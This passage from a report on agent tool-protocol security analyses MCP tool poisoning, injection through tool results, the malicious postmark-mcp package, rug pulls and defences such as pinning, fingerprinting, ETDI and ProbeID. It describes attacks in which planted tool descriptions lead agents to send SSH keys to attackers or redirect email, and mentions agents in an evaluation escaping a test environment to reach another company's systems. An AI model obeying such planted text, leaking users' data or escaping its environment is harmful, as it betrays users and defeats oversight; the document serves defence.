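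The other analysis looked at whether the stages of a transaction fit together. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for message sequences that break a stated property. Many of the properties had this form:

if an effect happens at time i, a matching requirement was met at some time j < i.

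For example, if a shop delivers goods, someone should already have paid for those same goods. Jiang and colleagues ran 86 cases across the four protocols and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. For each violation they kept, they identified the missing link between stages, added it to the model and confirmed that the property then held. These totals are not specific to AP2, but the results show that individually valid steps can together produce a payment or delivery that doesn't match the original authorization.

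### Misled agents and misused data

Critics of signed delegation argue that a chain of signatures shows who authorized what, but not whether an agent in the middle was misled or used the data properly. Three cases involving the invoice checker can test this argument.

Suppose text hidden in an invoice leads the checker to search for another customer's records. If the archive requires proof that the request concerns the firm's own records, it will refuse, so the delegation record prevents the harm even though the checker was misled. Signed limits are more useful here than the argument implies, because they can work without anyone detecting the deception.

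Suppose the hidden text leads the checker to report that a false invoice is correct. The checker has still read only what it was allowed to read and returned its result to the right client. AIP can attach a signature to the result identifying the agent that made the claim, but Prakash acknowledges that the signature doesn't make the claim true. The firm would need an employee or an independent agent to check the invoice again.

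Finally, suppose the checker's company keeps a copy of the invoice and uses the prices for its own business. The critics are right about this case. The firm authorized the checker to read the prices, and the company needs no further token to copy them internally. InterSAGE's signed record of actions might reveal the copying, but the firm would have to trust software on a machine that the checker's company runs.

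Signed limits help most when the harmful act requires another request to a server that checks those limits. They work well for purchases, because a shop can compare the price with the limit. A server has no similar way to check whether an agent followed an instruction such as "Check this invoice honestly."

Narrower tokens help only while the agent stays within the system that enforces them. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached another company's systems. It attributes this to authority being tied to the agent rather than to the task. Narrower tokens might have limited what the agents could do with any credentials they found, but they wouldn't have stopped the agents from exploiting the flaw, because that didn't require permission.

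The firm can protect itself more simply before it delegates anything to the invoice checker. Its assistant can send only the one invoice instead of the supplier's whole folder, and leave out bank details that the check doesn't need. The checker's company then can't misuse the withheld data, whatever happens further down the chain.

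## Tool descriptions: text the model reads as guidance

The assistant's model determines what goes into each call, so withholding data from the invoice checker depends on that model. The model is influenced partly by text that other companies wrote, including the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply.

### How a tool's definition reaches the model

A tool's definition guides the model through its name, its description and its input schema, which lists the values the tool accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather tool as its example.

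| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | get_weather |
| Description | "Get current weather information for a location" |
| Input schema | One required text value, "location", explained as "City name or zip code" |

The host adds this definition to the model's context, the text the model receives as input. If the employee asks whether to take an umbrella in New York, the model can match the question to the description and produce a call with "New York" as the location. The explanation inside the schema shows that a city name is enough.

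The model doesn't see the tool's code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, express this as a formula. Write q for the user's request and Mᵢ for the name, description and schema of tool i. The model selects the tool

t* = argmaxᵢ P(tᵢ | q, Mᵢ).

The formula doesn't include the tool's code, so a tool that does something quite different from its description has the same chance of selection as an accurately described tool with the same text.

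A protocol could drop the free text and keep only names and data types, but models would make more mistakes. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, give the example of a tool for historical share prices. Its description included an instruction to use "start and end" but never defined them as inputs or gave a date format. In their scenario, users asked about a single month and the model fetched several years of prices. With another version of the tool, which defined a start date and an end date, each with its format, the model requested only the period it needed.

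Some hosts let the model search for tools when it needs them instead of loading every definition at the start. This saves space, but the model still relies on the descriptions it finds.

### What ordinary descriptions are like

Hasan and colleagues examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. They looked for "smells", a software engineering term for signs of likely trouble that are not themselves errors. Three language models scored six aspects of each description from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

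| Defect | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Limitations not stated | 89.8% |
| Little or no guidance on when and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Unclear inputs | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or poor examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56.0% |

At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions. The standard was demanding, since a description could fail just for lacking good examples, and agents did no measurably worse when the researchers removed examples from improved descriptions. Three models, and no people, scored the descriptions. The researchers argue that models are the intended readers, and the three agreed well on every aspect except examples, where agreement was moderate. The figure for unclear purpose is probably more worrying. The whole description of one official invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

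Companies and other official organisations maintained 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintained the other 80. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any of the six aspects. With only 23 official servers, they could have missed a modest difference, but a well-known name does not guarantee a careful description.

When Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions to fill the gaps, the longer descriptions raised agents' success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points. They also raised the number of steps by a median of 67%, and results got worse in 4 of 24 combinations of model and subject area.

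Some descriptions lack detail and are also wrong. Wang and colleagues found incorrect explanations of what an input means in 3,449 of 10,831 servers. A model that follows such an explanation can send the wrong data to a non-malicious server.

All this makes a malicious description harder to recognise, because descriptions written in good faith often contain odd or misleading wording too. A command to the model isn't suspicious in itself. Hasan and colleagues cite the description of a tool called Sequential Thinking as a good example, and it includes ten instructions on how the model should work. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, also found several honest descriptions on public servers that told the model to use a neighbouring tool instead.

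### Tool poisoning and three similar problems

In tool poisoning, the planted text can be in a tool's description or in the schema's explanation of an input. Three other problems can have similar effects but have different causes and need different remedies.

| Problem | Where the fault is | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | The tool's definition | Once the model has the definition in view |
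| Malicious server code | The program behind the tool | When the tool runs |
| Injection through results | The content that a tool returns | After the call |
| Poor description | The tool's definition, without intent to deceive | When the model selects a tool or fills in its inputs |

The malicious package postmark-mcp copied a legitimate email tool through fifteen clean releases, then added one line of code that secretly sent the attacker a copy of every email (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi Security, which discovered it in September 2025, called it the first real malicious MCP server. The attack didn't depend on the model following a planted instruction, so a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have leaked the same emails. Reading only the tool's description wouldn't have revealed the malicious code either.

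Injection through results can happen even when the server's author is honest. The file server that returned the document a stranger had planted in the customer's folder was only returning what the folder contained. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, makes the same point about a server that connects an assistant to WhatsApp, where anyone who can message the user can put text in front of the model. The NSA extends the warning to chains of agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

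A poor description can also lead a model to send too much data, just as the share-price tool's description led it to fetch too much. The developer can fix this by correcting the description. But correcting a poisoned tool's description would leave the firm connected to a server whose author had tried to deceive it.

### What Invariant Labs disclosed

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a developer of security software for agents. The notice reported two experiments in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It also named Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier as susceptible, but Cursor was the only application it reported testing.

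In the first experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to add numbers, it read a type of settings file that often holds credentials for other servers, as well as the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. It then passed the contents to the malicious server as an extra input to the addition tool.

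Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box showed a simple summary of the tool, and even its expanded view left out part of the input, including the key. The model could read the tool's full description, while the user saw neither the instructions in it nor the data about to leave the computer.

The second experiment used two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another addition tool. The addition tool's description contained false information about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to email a specific person, the agent sent the email to the attacker's address instead. The attack didn't require the user to use the addition tool. The agent didn't mention the change of recipient, which appeared only in the details of the call.

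This is a serious result for anyone who connects several servers. In the formula from Wang and colleagues, a tool's chance of selection depends on its own definition. The email experiment shows that an agent's next call, c, can depend on every definition in view:

P(c | q, M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ).

If the firm added a weather server to its assistant, an instruction planted in the weather tool's description could change where the assistant sends customers' mail. As with the document planted in the customer's folder, nothing in the request would cause the mail server to reject it, even if the mail server's own description and code were faultless.

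A later demonstration by Invariant Labs used the same kind of influence against the trusted WhatsApp server. The NSA reports that a malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose message data from the WhatsApp server without the user's notice or approval. The malicious server had shown a harmless description at installation and changed it afterwards.

Invariant Labs recommended three changes:

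- Clients should show users the full tool descriptions and make clear which text the model sees.
- Clients should pin the version of each server and its tools, using a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) to detect changes.
- Developers should put stricter boundaries between servers and control the data that passes from one to another.

The company sold software for the last of these, so it had a commercial interest in the problem. The first two need no special product. The experiments show that the attacks were possible in Cursor in early 2025, but the notice includes no success rate.

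### The argument that a server can influence the whole session

The case against trusting descriptions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The authors of servers write the tool descriptions.
2. Hosts place those descriptions in the model's context.
3. Models can't reliably separate guidance about a tool from commands about other things.
4. Therefore, connecting a server gives its author influence over the whole session.

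A host doesn't have to use the descriptions that server authors write. For their experiments, Hasan and colleagues built a component that replaced the servers' descriptions with improved ones and left the servers' code unchanged. The firm in the example could write its own descriptions for the few tools its assistant needs. It would have to revise them whenever a tool changed, and it couldn't write them in advance for every server an agent might find by itself.

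The evidence that hosts pass on the original text is strong. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the code of eleven widely used agent frameworks (libraries that connect models to tools) and also tested OpenAI's API without a framework. In all twelve configurations, the descriptions reached the model without validation. About fifty frameworks support MCP, so some of those they didn't examine may behave differently.

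When the researchers reported such findings, the vendors didn't accept fault. LangChain replied that its library should pass on the information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that its AutoGen framework's documentation describes those servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other service.

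This position is coherent, but it relies on a broad meaning of "trusted". The firm may trust a weather company to report the temperature. Under the vendors' assumption, it must also trust that company to write instructions for an assistant that reads customer files, and a login doesn't establish that kind of trust.

The premise that models follow instructions planted in tool descriptions has weakened since 2025. Newer models often refuse them, and in tests by Shaikh and Montaruli the attack success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. A firm with a resistant model is much safer than the original disclosure suggests. But this protection depends on the model rather than on MCP. A server's author can't know which model a host uses, and the host can change models without telling anyone.

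Even a better model can't always tell from a tool's description whether it is malicious. Many poisoned descriptions are easy to recognise, since few honest tools need a user's private keys. Requests for business data are harder to judge. Microsoft guidance published in June 2026 describes an agent that checks suppliers' invoices and uses an outside server to validate bank details. An altered tool description leads the agent to attach a summary of unpaid invoices to a routine request. The tool is on the approved list, the analyst has permission to read the invoices, and the outbound call goes to an approved server. Microsoft concludes that the agent can't distinguish its owner's instructions from those inserted by whoever maintains the tool. A cautious model might still refuse to send the summary, but it would have to judge whether the request was plausible, because nothing in the definition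 proves who had the authority to make it.

The conclusion holds if "influence" means less than control, since the model may ignore the text and the host may block the resulting call. But a malicious description can affect the model before it calls any tool, so it may already have shaped the request that the user is asked to approve. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) argues that this defeats one of MCP's safety principles, which requires a user's consent before a tool runs.

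Honest developers can also influence which tools a model selects. When Wang and colleagues made servers that did the same job compete, the server whose description met their quality standard won 72% of the selections, compared with a baseline of 20%. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to write for the model, and it can be hard to tell a clear description from an advertisement. OpenAI forbids descriptions that favour or disparage other apps, or that try to steer the model away from another app's tools. In an earlier policy, Anthropic told developers that their descriptions shouldn't create confusion or conflict with other servers in its directory.

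Servers can also interfere with one another by accident. Wang and colleagues found repeated tool names on 73% of the servers they studied. If two servers offer a tool called "search", the model or the host may pick the wrong one. Model Context Protocol advises clients to tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name.

If a host gave each server a separate context, one server's tool descriptions wouldn't influence the use of another's, but the host would still have to deal with tool results. The assistant wouldn't see the weather tool's description while writing an email. But an employee who wants to email tomorrow's forecast to a customer needs the weather server's answer in that email, and the answer is also text from an outside author.

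Willison argues that the underlying problem arises whenever a model with tools can encounter untrusted text, not only in MCP. That is correct, so moving to another protocol with free-text descriptions wouldn't solve the problem. MCP does make it more common, because users can easily connect tools from unknown authors.

### A weather tool that requests the whole conversation

The poisoned tools in the disclosure hid what they were doing. Suppose instead that the firm's weather tool has a second input called "conversation", and its description includes an open request for the full conversation "for better results". The employee discusses a customer's contract with the assistant, then asks about the weather for a site visit.

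The developer could have an honest reason. Earlier messages might contain the date of the visit or mention work on a roof, in which case a warning about wind would be useful. The developer could also be collecting conversations to sell. Trail of Bits lists the theft of conversation history among its MCP disclosures. The tool definition could be exactly the same in either case.

The login can't separate them, because it succeeds whatever the weather company intends to do with the conversation.

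Scopes don't help either, because they limit what the client may do at the server, not what the server may request from the client. Suppose the token has the weather server as its audience and a single scope, "weather:read". The call for a forecast needs only that scope, so the server accepts it. Even with these minimal permissions, the assistant can disclose the contract without using the file server, because the text is already in the conversation.

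It is also unclear whether this counts as tool poisoning, which Invariant Labs defined as an attack using instructions that are visible to models but not to users. The weather developer hasn't hidden anything, but many clients don't show descriptions to users, so the employee may never see the request. Whether the text is "hidden" depends on the client's design as much as on the developer's intentions.

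A more useful test is whether the tool needs the data. OpenAI applies a test like this to apps for ChatGPT. Its rules require inputs to relate directly to a tool's purpose, and they distinguish among the possible inputs to a weather tool.

| Input | How it might improve a forecast | Under OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| City or postcode | Identifies the place | Acceptable, as it relates directly to the purpose |
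| GPS coordinates | Give a more local forecast | Prohibited; the tool should use the approximate location that the system shares |
| A short note of the user's purpose | Could prompt a warning about wind for roof work | Acceptable if it meaningfully improves the result without collecting more than reasonably necessary |
| The full conversation | Might contain any of the above | Prohibited |

The rules specifically exclude a conversation history requested "just in case". Anthropic likewise forbids software in its directory from collecting extraneous conversation data, even for logging. The weather tool would violate both policies, and neither company would have to prove a bad motive. That seems the right approach, because a short note or a date field could give an honest tool nearly all the benefit of the full history.

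These are conditions for a listing in a company's directory, though. MCP itself has no such rule, so if the firm connects to the weather server directly, nobody has applied the test on the firm's behalf. A reviewer would also have to judge less obvious cases, such as a legal research tool that requests three paragraphs of background. Some legal questions need that much, but the background could contain a client's secrets.

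The firm can test whether the tool needs the "conversation" input by removing it from the schema before the model sees it, then asking for a forecast. If the forecast arrives, the tool didn't need the input. If the server rejects the call, the firm can look for another weather service.

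## Approval: labels, consent and tools that change afterwards

Someone had read the weather tool's definition, so the firm could test whether the tool needed its "conversation" input. An employee who connects a server rarely reads its tools' definitions. The employee clicks "Allow" in a window, and the host records an approval. The value of that approval depends on what the window showed and what the server's owner does later.

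### What an employee approves

Suppose an employee finds a mail server in a public package directory and adds it to the assistant. The employee could mean to approve any of four things.

| What the employee means to approve | What the host can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher ("I trust this company") | The name on the package | Whether that company published it |
| A version ("Colleagues already use this") | A version number | What the next version will do |
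| A description ("It sends mail") | The tool's text | Whether the code matches the text |
| An action ("Send this message to this customer") | The tool's name and inputs | What the server does after it receives them |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the host application decide what to ask the user about. Its specification says applications "should" show which tools the model can use, display a tool's inputs before a call and let a person refuse the call. These are only recommendations, so a host that never asks anyone still follows the specification. In practice, most clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it, according to *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 blog post from Model Context Protocol.

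Approving each action is the most precise option, but the approval prompt shows only what the host sends. If the mail server's code then adds a recipient, the employee will have approved an accurate summary of the request but won't know everywhere the message went.

### Four annotations and their defaults

A server can label its own tools to help hosts decide when to ask for approval. MCP introduced these labels, called tool annotations, in March 2025. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour, each with a yes-or-no value.

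| Annotation | What "yes" means | Value if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | No | Skip the confirmation if "yes" |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | Show a warning if "yes" |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure if "yes" |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties or content | Yes | Check the output for untrusted text if "yes" |

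By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Labels are optional so that servers are easy to write, and many servers have none. Clients also differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, so one may ask for approval before running an unlabelled tool that deletes something, and another may not.

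Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers left each client to weigh these labels based on the information it has about the server.

### The dispute over untrusted labels

When the maintainers first discussed annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers said the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but asked what use a client could make of a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and having clients distrust hints by default.

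For unknown servers, Hosmer's position seems close to right. The defaults already treat an unlabelled tool as destructive, so a label can only make a client less careful. A "destructive" label changes nothing for a client that applies the defaults. A "read-only" label could let the client skip a prompt, but only if the client trusts the label, and an operator who wants to delete a user's files has every reason to label the tool "read-only".

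The maintainers now defend four uses of annotations, most of which depend on knowing the server. The most common is deciding when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a trusted server's read-only tools without asking but show a list of files before deleting them. A company could also base policy on annotations from its own internal servers and treat those from unknown servers as information only. The blog post calls this more of an opportunity than a widely shipped feature.

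Labels can also help people understand their tools and supply information to policy software. When the post appeared, no client let users filter tools by annotation. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Policy software can combine labels with other evidence, so an occasional wrong label does less harm. Large companies want more labels than MCP offers, but developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach.

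### Hints and contracts

The maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which is enforced. They say that a proposed label that is useful only if it is true belongs in the authorization layer, the connection or the runtime.

The reading tool on the firm's file server can have the label "read-only", which is a hint. The firm can also give the assistant a token with "files:read" but not "files:write". If the server checks scopes correctly, it will then reject any attempt to change a contract, regardless of the labels. If the firm must not lose the contracts, it needs to limit the token's scopes in this way.

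By this test, readOnlyHint is an awkward case, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the label is true. The maintainers recommend using the label where the client already trusts the server, and relying for safety guarantees on controls that don't depend on it. That is reasonable for a company's internal servers, but it is much less help to people who have just installed a stranger's package, who most need a warning.

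### Why risk depends on which tools share a session

Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for the whole set. An agent is at risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Three tools in the running example supply these capabilities in different combinations:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | A way out |
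|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's file | Yes | Yes, if outsiders can add documents | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Get a weather forecast | No | Yes, in the result | Yes, in the inputs |

Write pᵢ, uᵢ and eᵢ for the three columns, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A session has all three capabilities when

max(pᵢ) × max(uᵢ) × max(eᵢ) = 1.

The file tool and the mail tool each give 0 alone, but together they give 1. An assistant that has both and follows a planted instruction could mail a customer's folder to a stranger, even if neither tool has changed and both are labelled accurately.

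The file tool and the weather tool also give 1, even with no mail server connected. A weather tool can be read-only and still receive private text through its inputs. The text would reach only the weather company, so this combination is less dangerous unless that company is dishonest or careless with its logs.

The existing labels would not cover all of this. The file server's developer could reasonably set openWorldHint to "no" because the tool reads only the firm's own storage, even though outsiders wrote some of the documents there. The maintainers acknowledge that the meaning of "external" depends on where a server runs.

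Researchers have demonstrated the problem by planting text in the description of a calendar event, using an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The maintainers regard the code tool as the critical part, and note that an agent with unrestricted command-line access is exposed with or without MCP. However, MCP makes such combinations of tools easy to assemble.

### Keeping dangerous tools apart

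One remedy is to label tools by what they contribute to an attack. Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg in which red tools expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue tools take critical actions that an attacker shouldn't be able to trigger. The agent avoids mixing the two colours. Kellogg had about 200 tools, so he listed them in a spreadsheet and used a language model to label them according to written criteria.

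The person who runs the agent assigns these colours, so a dishonest server can't choose its own. But the firm's assistant needs both colours, because employees read customers' files and then write to customers. A ban on mixing colours would stop the leak, but it would also make the assistant much less useful.

A host could instead track the order of events. It would let the assistant send mail freely until the assistant read a document an outsider might have written. After that, the host would block outgoing mail or ask the employee to approve each message. This is more practical, but the employee would still see a prompt for most customer emails, because the assistant usually reads the file first.

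Only the host can apply this rule, as with a rule about where a customer's text may go. MCP no longer has a session in which to record what the assistant has read, and the current specification forbids a server from changing its list of tools as a side effect of another request. So if the firm wants the sending tool to disappear after the assistant opens a customer's file, the host has to remove it.

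### The proposed trust and sensitivity annotations

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed labels for the data that tools return. The labels would cover sensitive data, private data, open-world content, possible malicious activity and the data's source, according to a November 2025 summary that Morrow linked to *SEP-1862*, a related Model Context Protocol proposal for checks before a call. The labels would persist as the agent continued its work. Each item returned by a search could have its own labels.

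In the example, the file server could mark a contract "private", and the host could refuse to pass it to an open-world tool. The firm has good reason to label the contract honestly, because it runs the file server and wants to protect the contract. A label that marks outside content as harmless is less useful, because a dishonest weather server could apply it to its own output. The host would do better to treat all such output as untrusted. Either way, the firm would need an exception to the block on private contracts, because it sometimes has to send a customer that customer's own contract.

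The annotations proposed in SEP-1913 are not part of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed the proposal as a draft in April 2026. The proposal is missing from MCP's index of accepted and final proposals, whose latest entry dates from October. The interest group that discusses annotations can make recommendations but can't change the specification. The group is still considering whether results should have labels and whether a tool's labels should be able to change between calls.

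### Changes after approval

Labels and prompts describe a tool at one moment. After an employee approves a server, its owner can rewrite a tool's description, replace its code or move the service to another address. A malicious change of this kind is called a rug pull. Invariant Labs used one in its WhatsApp demonstration.

MCP allows a server's list of tools to change. The server "should" notify subscribed clients when this happens, but the notice doesn't include what changed, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one. An attacker can choose not to send the notice. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reported in March that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

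A tool can also change after the user has approved it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) point out in *ETDI* that clients often record approvals by tool name, so an altered tool with the same name keeps its approval.

Honest developers change their servers often. The public MCP registry keeps a history of each server's short description, packages and web addresses, but not of its tool definitions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared the entries of 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed at least one of those fields, and 40.6% had made what Kraishan calls a silent change, in which the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes.

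The figure for silent changes is less alarming than it sounds, because about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had edited their registry description. This summary of at most 100 characters is separate from the tool descriptions a server sends to the model. More seriously, 370 servers, or 4.2%, had kept their registry name while moving to a different host. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

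Over a shorter period, far fewer entries change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the whole registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% had a change to their description. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, so a typical user might see none for months and then several in a week from one server.

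Tools seem to change more than their registry entries. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of the servers it studied had modified 32.5% of their initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. A client that asked for approval after every change would therefore often ask about ordinary maintenance.

### The postmark-mcp update

The best-documented case of a harmful change after approval is postmark-mcp, a malicious package that began copying users' emails to its developer after fifteen clean versions. The developer took the code of a genuine MCP server from the email company Postmark and published it under the same name on npm, a public directory of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

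Koi, the security company that discovered the change, reports that its monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 for suspicious behaviour. The developer's only change was to add one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of every message. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also identifies version 1.0.16 as the first malicious one.

According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded postmark-mcp on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the fifteen clean versions covered about two days. Koi's account, which describes how a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, suggests a longer track record. A user who counted releases would have been reassured despite the package's short history.

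OSV published its entry on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. A firm that waited two weeks before installing any update would have avoided this one, but the same delay would leave it exposed for two weeks whenever an update fixed a security flaw.

The scale of the harm is uncertain. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. If each organisation lost 10 to 50 emails a day, the total would be 3,000 to 15,000 a day. But The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads in total, and one organisation can download a package many times. Koi also sells software that detects such packages, so its figure is best treated as a rough upper estimate.

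No approval an employee might have given would have exposed the theft. The publisher's name was false. The tool still sent mail as described, and its labels could have stayed accurate. A prompt before each message would have shown the recipient chosen by the model, but not the one that the server's code added later. The developer deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working.

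### Fixing a version

The simplest protection is pinning, which means installing one exact version and refusing automatic updates. An employee who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line of code.

Pinning works best for a package that runs on the user's own computer. The operator of a remote server runs the code and can replace it without the client downloading anything. Even a local package may depend on something outside it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions. A changed response isn't necessarily malicious, since a tool may rely on a web service that its author doesn't control.

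### Fingerprinting definitions

A client can also store a fingerprint of each tool's definition and ask again if it changes. Write d for the definition, J(d) for a standard form with its fields in a fixed order, and H for a one-way function. At approval the client stores

f₀ = H(J(d₀)).

Each time the client fetches the list of tools, it hashes each tool's JSON definition and stops if the hash differs from the one saved when the user approved the tool. This catches a rewritten description or a new input, even if the server sends no notice.

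The client has to prepare the text the same way each time it computes a fingerprint. In one case, the original software had removed extra spaces before computing fingerprints, but Bharti recomputed them without that step and wrongly flagged 34 of 781 records as out of date. A client with that fault would interrupt users over changes nobody had made.

Fingerprinting a tool's definition can't detect new code if the definition stays the same. A client that fingerprinted postmark-mcp's definition would have found the same value before and after the theft began.

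### Signed definitions: the ETDI proposal

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in June 2025, adds the publisher's identity to the fingerprint. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, inputs, version and required permissions.
2. The client verifies the signature with a public key that it already associates with the publisher.
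3. The client compares the version and fingerprint with those the user approved.
4. If either has changed, the client asks the user again. It asks even if the version number is the same but the content differs.

ETDI would help against impersonation. Bhatt and colleagues call this "tool poisoning", although that term usually means instructions planted in a tool's definition. If Postmark had signed its tools and clients had refused unsigned ones, the false package would have failed at the second step. Clients would need Postmark's key to check the signature, and A2A's card signatures have the same problem.

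ETDI is weaker against a dishonest publisher. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool whose provider secretly changes the server's code to upload the user's financial documents, but leaves the version number at 1.0. ETDI requires a new version for any change in function, but a dishonest provider can ignore that rule. Bhatt and colleagues add an optional fingerprint of the tool's interface with the service behind it. The fingerprint would reveal a new kind of request or response, but the wallpaper tool could copy documents without changing that interface.

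They acknowledge other drawbacks, including key management, slower calls and the burden of repeated approval. Tool providers and client developers would also have to adopt the scheme widely. MCP's index of accepted proposals lists no proposal for signed tool definitions. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes a similar scheme in an individual draft submitted to the IETF without the backing of a working group. Sharif published a second version in August 2026.

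### Registry checks

A registry could compare versions of a server's tool definitions once, so that each client doesn't have to. Kraishan recommends that the MCP registry store every version and publish the differences in a form that clients can read. If the server moved to another host, the user would have to consent again.

Until then, Kraishan suggests that clients remember the host and package fingerprint they first saw and warn the user about any difference. This method, called trust on first use, catches a later substitution, but if the package was already malicious when the client first saw it, the client will accept it and warn only if it changes.

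A registry can't inspect code that runs on someone else's computer. It would detect that a remote server had moved to a new address, but not that its owner had replaced the program at the old address. A server's popularity doesn't reliably indicate its security either. Kraishan found almost no correlation between the number of GitHub stars a server's code had and the number of security problems a scanner found in it.

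### Testing what a tool does

Chen and colleagues propose checking a tool's behaviour instead of its text. Their system, ProbeID, records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Later it repeats a secret selection of m inputs and calculates the average difference,

D = (1/m) Σ d(rᵢ, r′ᵢ),

where rᵢ is the original response, r′ᵢ is the new one and d ranges from 0 to 1. If D is too large, the client doesn't use the tool.

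In a test with an AI agent, altered tools corrupted 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and 9 of 16 with it. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored inputs triggered the changed behaviour. ProbeID also can't detect an effect that never appears in a response. The postmark-mcp tool, for example, could have returned "sent" as usual while copying the message elsewhere. Testing a mail tool this way also means sending real messages, unless the firm sets up a test account.

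The remedies miss different things:

| Remedy | Changed description | New code, same description | Malicious when first approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning a version | Usually prevents it in a local package | Usually prevents it in a local package | Misses it |
| Fingerprinting definitions | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| ETDI | Detects it | Misses it if the publisher hides it and the interface is unchanged | Can catch an impostor, but not a dishonest publisher |
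| Registry checks proposed by Kraishan | Detect it | Can flag a new package version or host, but not new code at the same address | Miss it |
| ProbeID | Doesn't check it | Detects it only if a tested response changes | Misses it |

The last column is the hardest to fix, because all of these methods compare a tool with an earlier version of itself or with its publisher's claims. Someone therefore has to examine the first version, and limit the damage if the examination misses something. For a mail server, the firm could route messages through its own mail system and block blind copies to unknown addresses. This would have stopped the postmark-mcp theft even if nobody knew the package was malicious.

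### Whether people notice what they approve

Fingerprints, ETDI and Kraishan's registry proposal all end with a question to a person. People who see many such questions may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The best direct evidence comes from a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

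Anthropic published these figures while promoting an automated replacement for the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also worked in a special environment where a mistake could not harm them. People may be more careful with their own files, but even if the testers had been three times as careful, most would still have approved the dangerous command.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous, but they are evidently willing to refuse when a question interests them.

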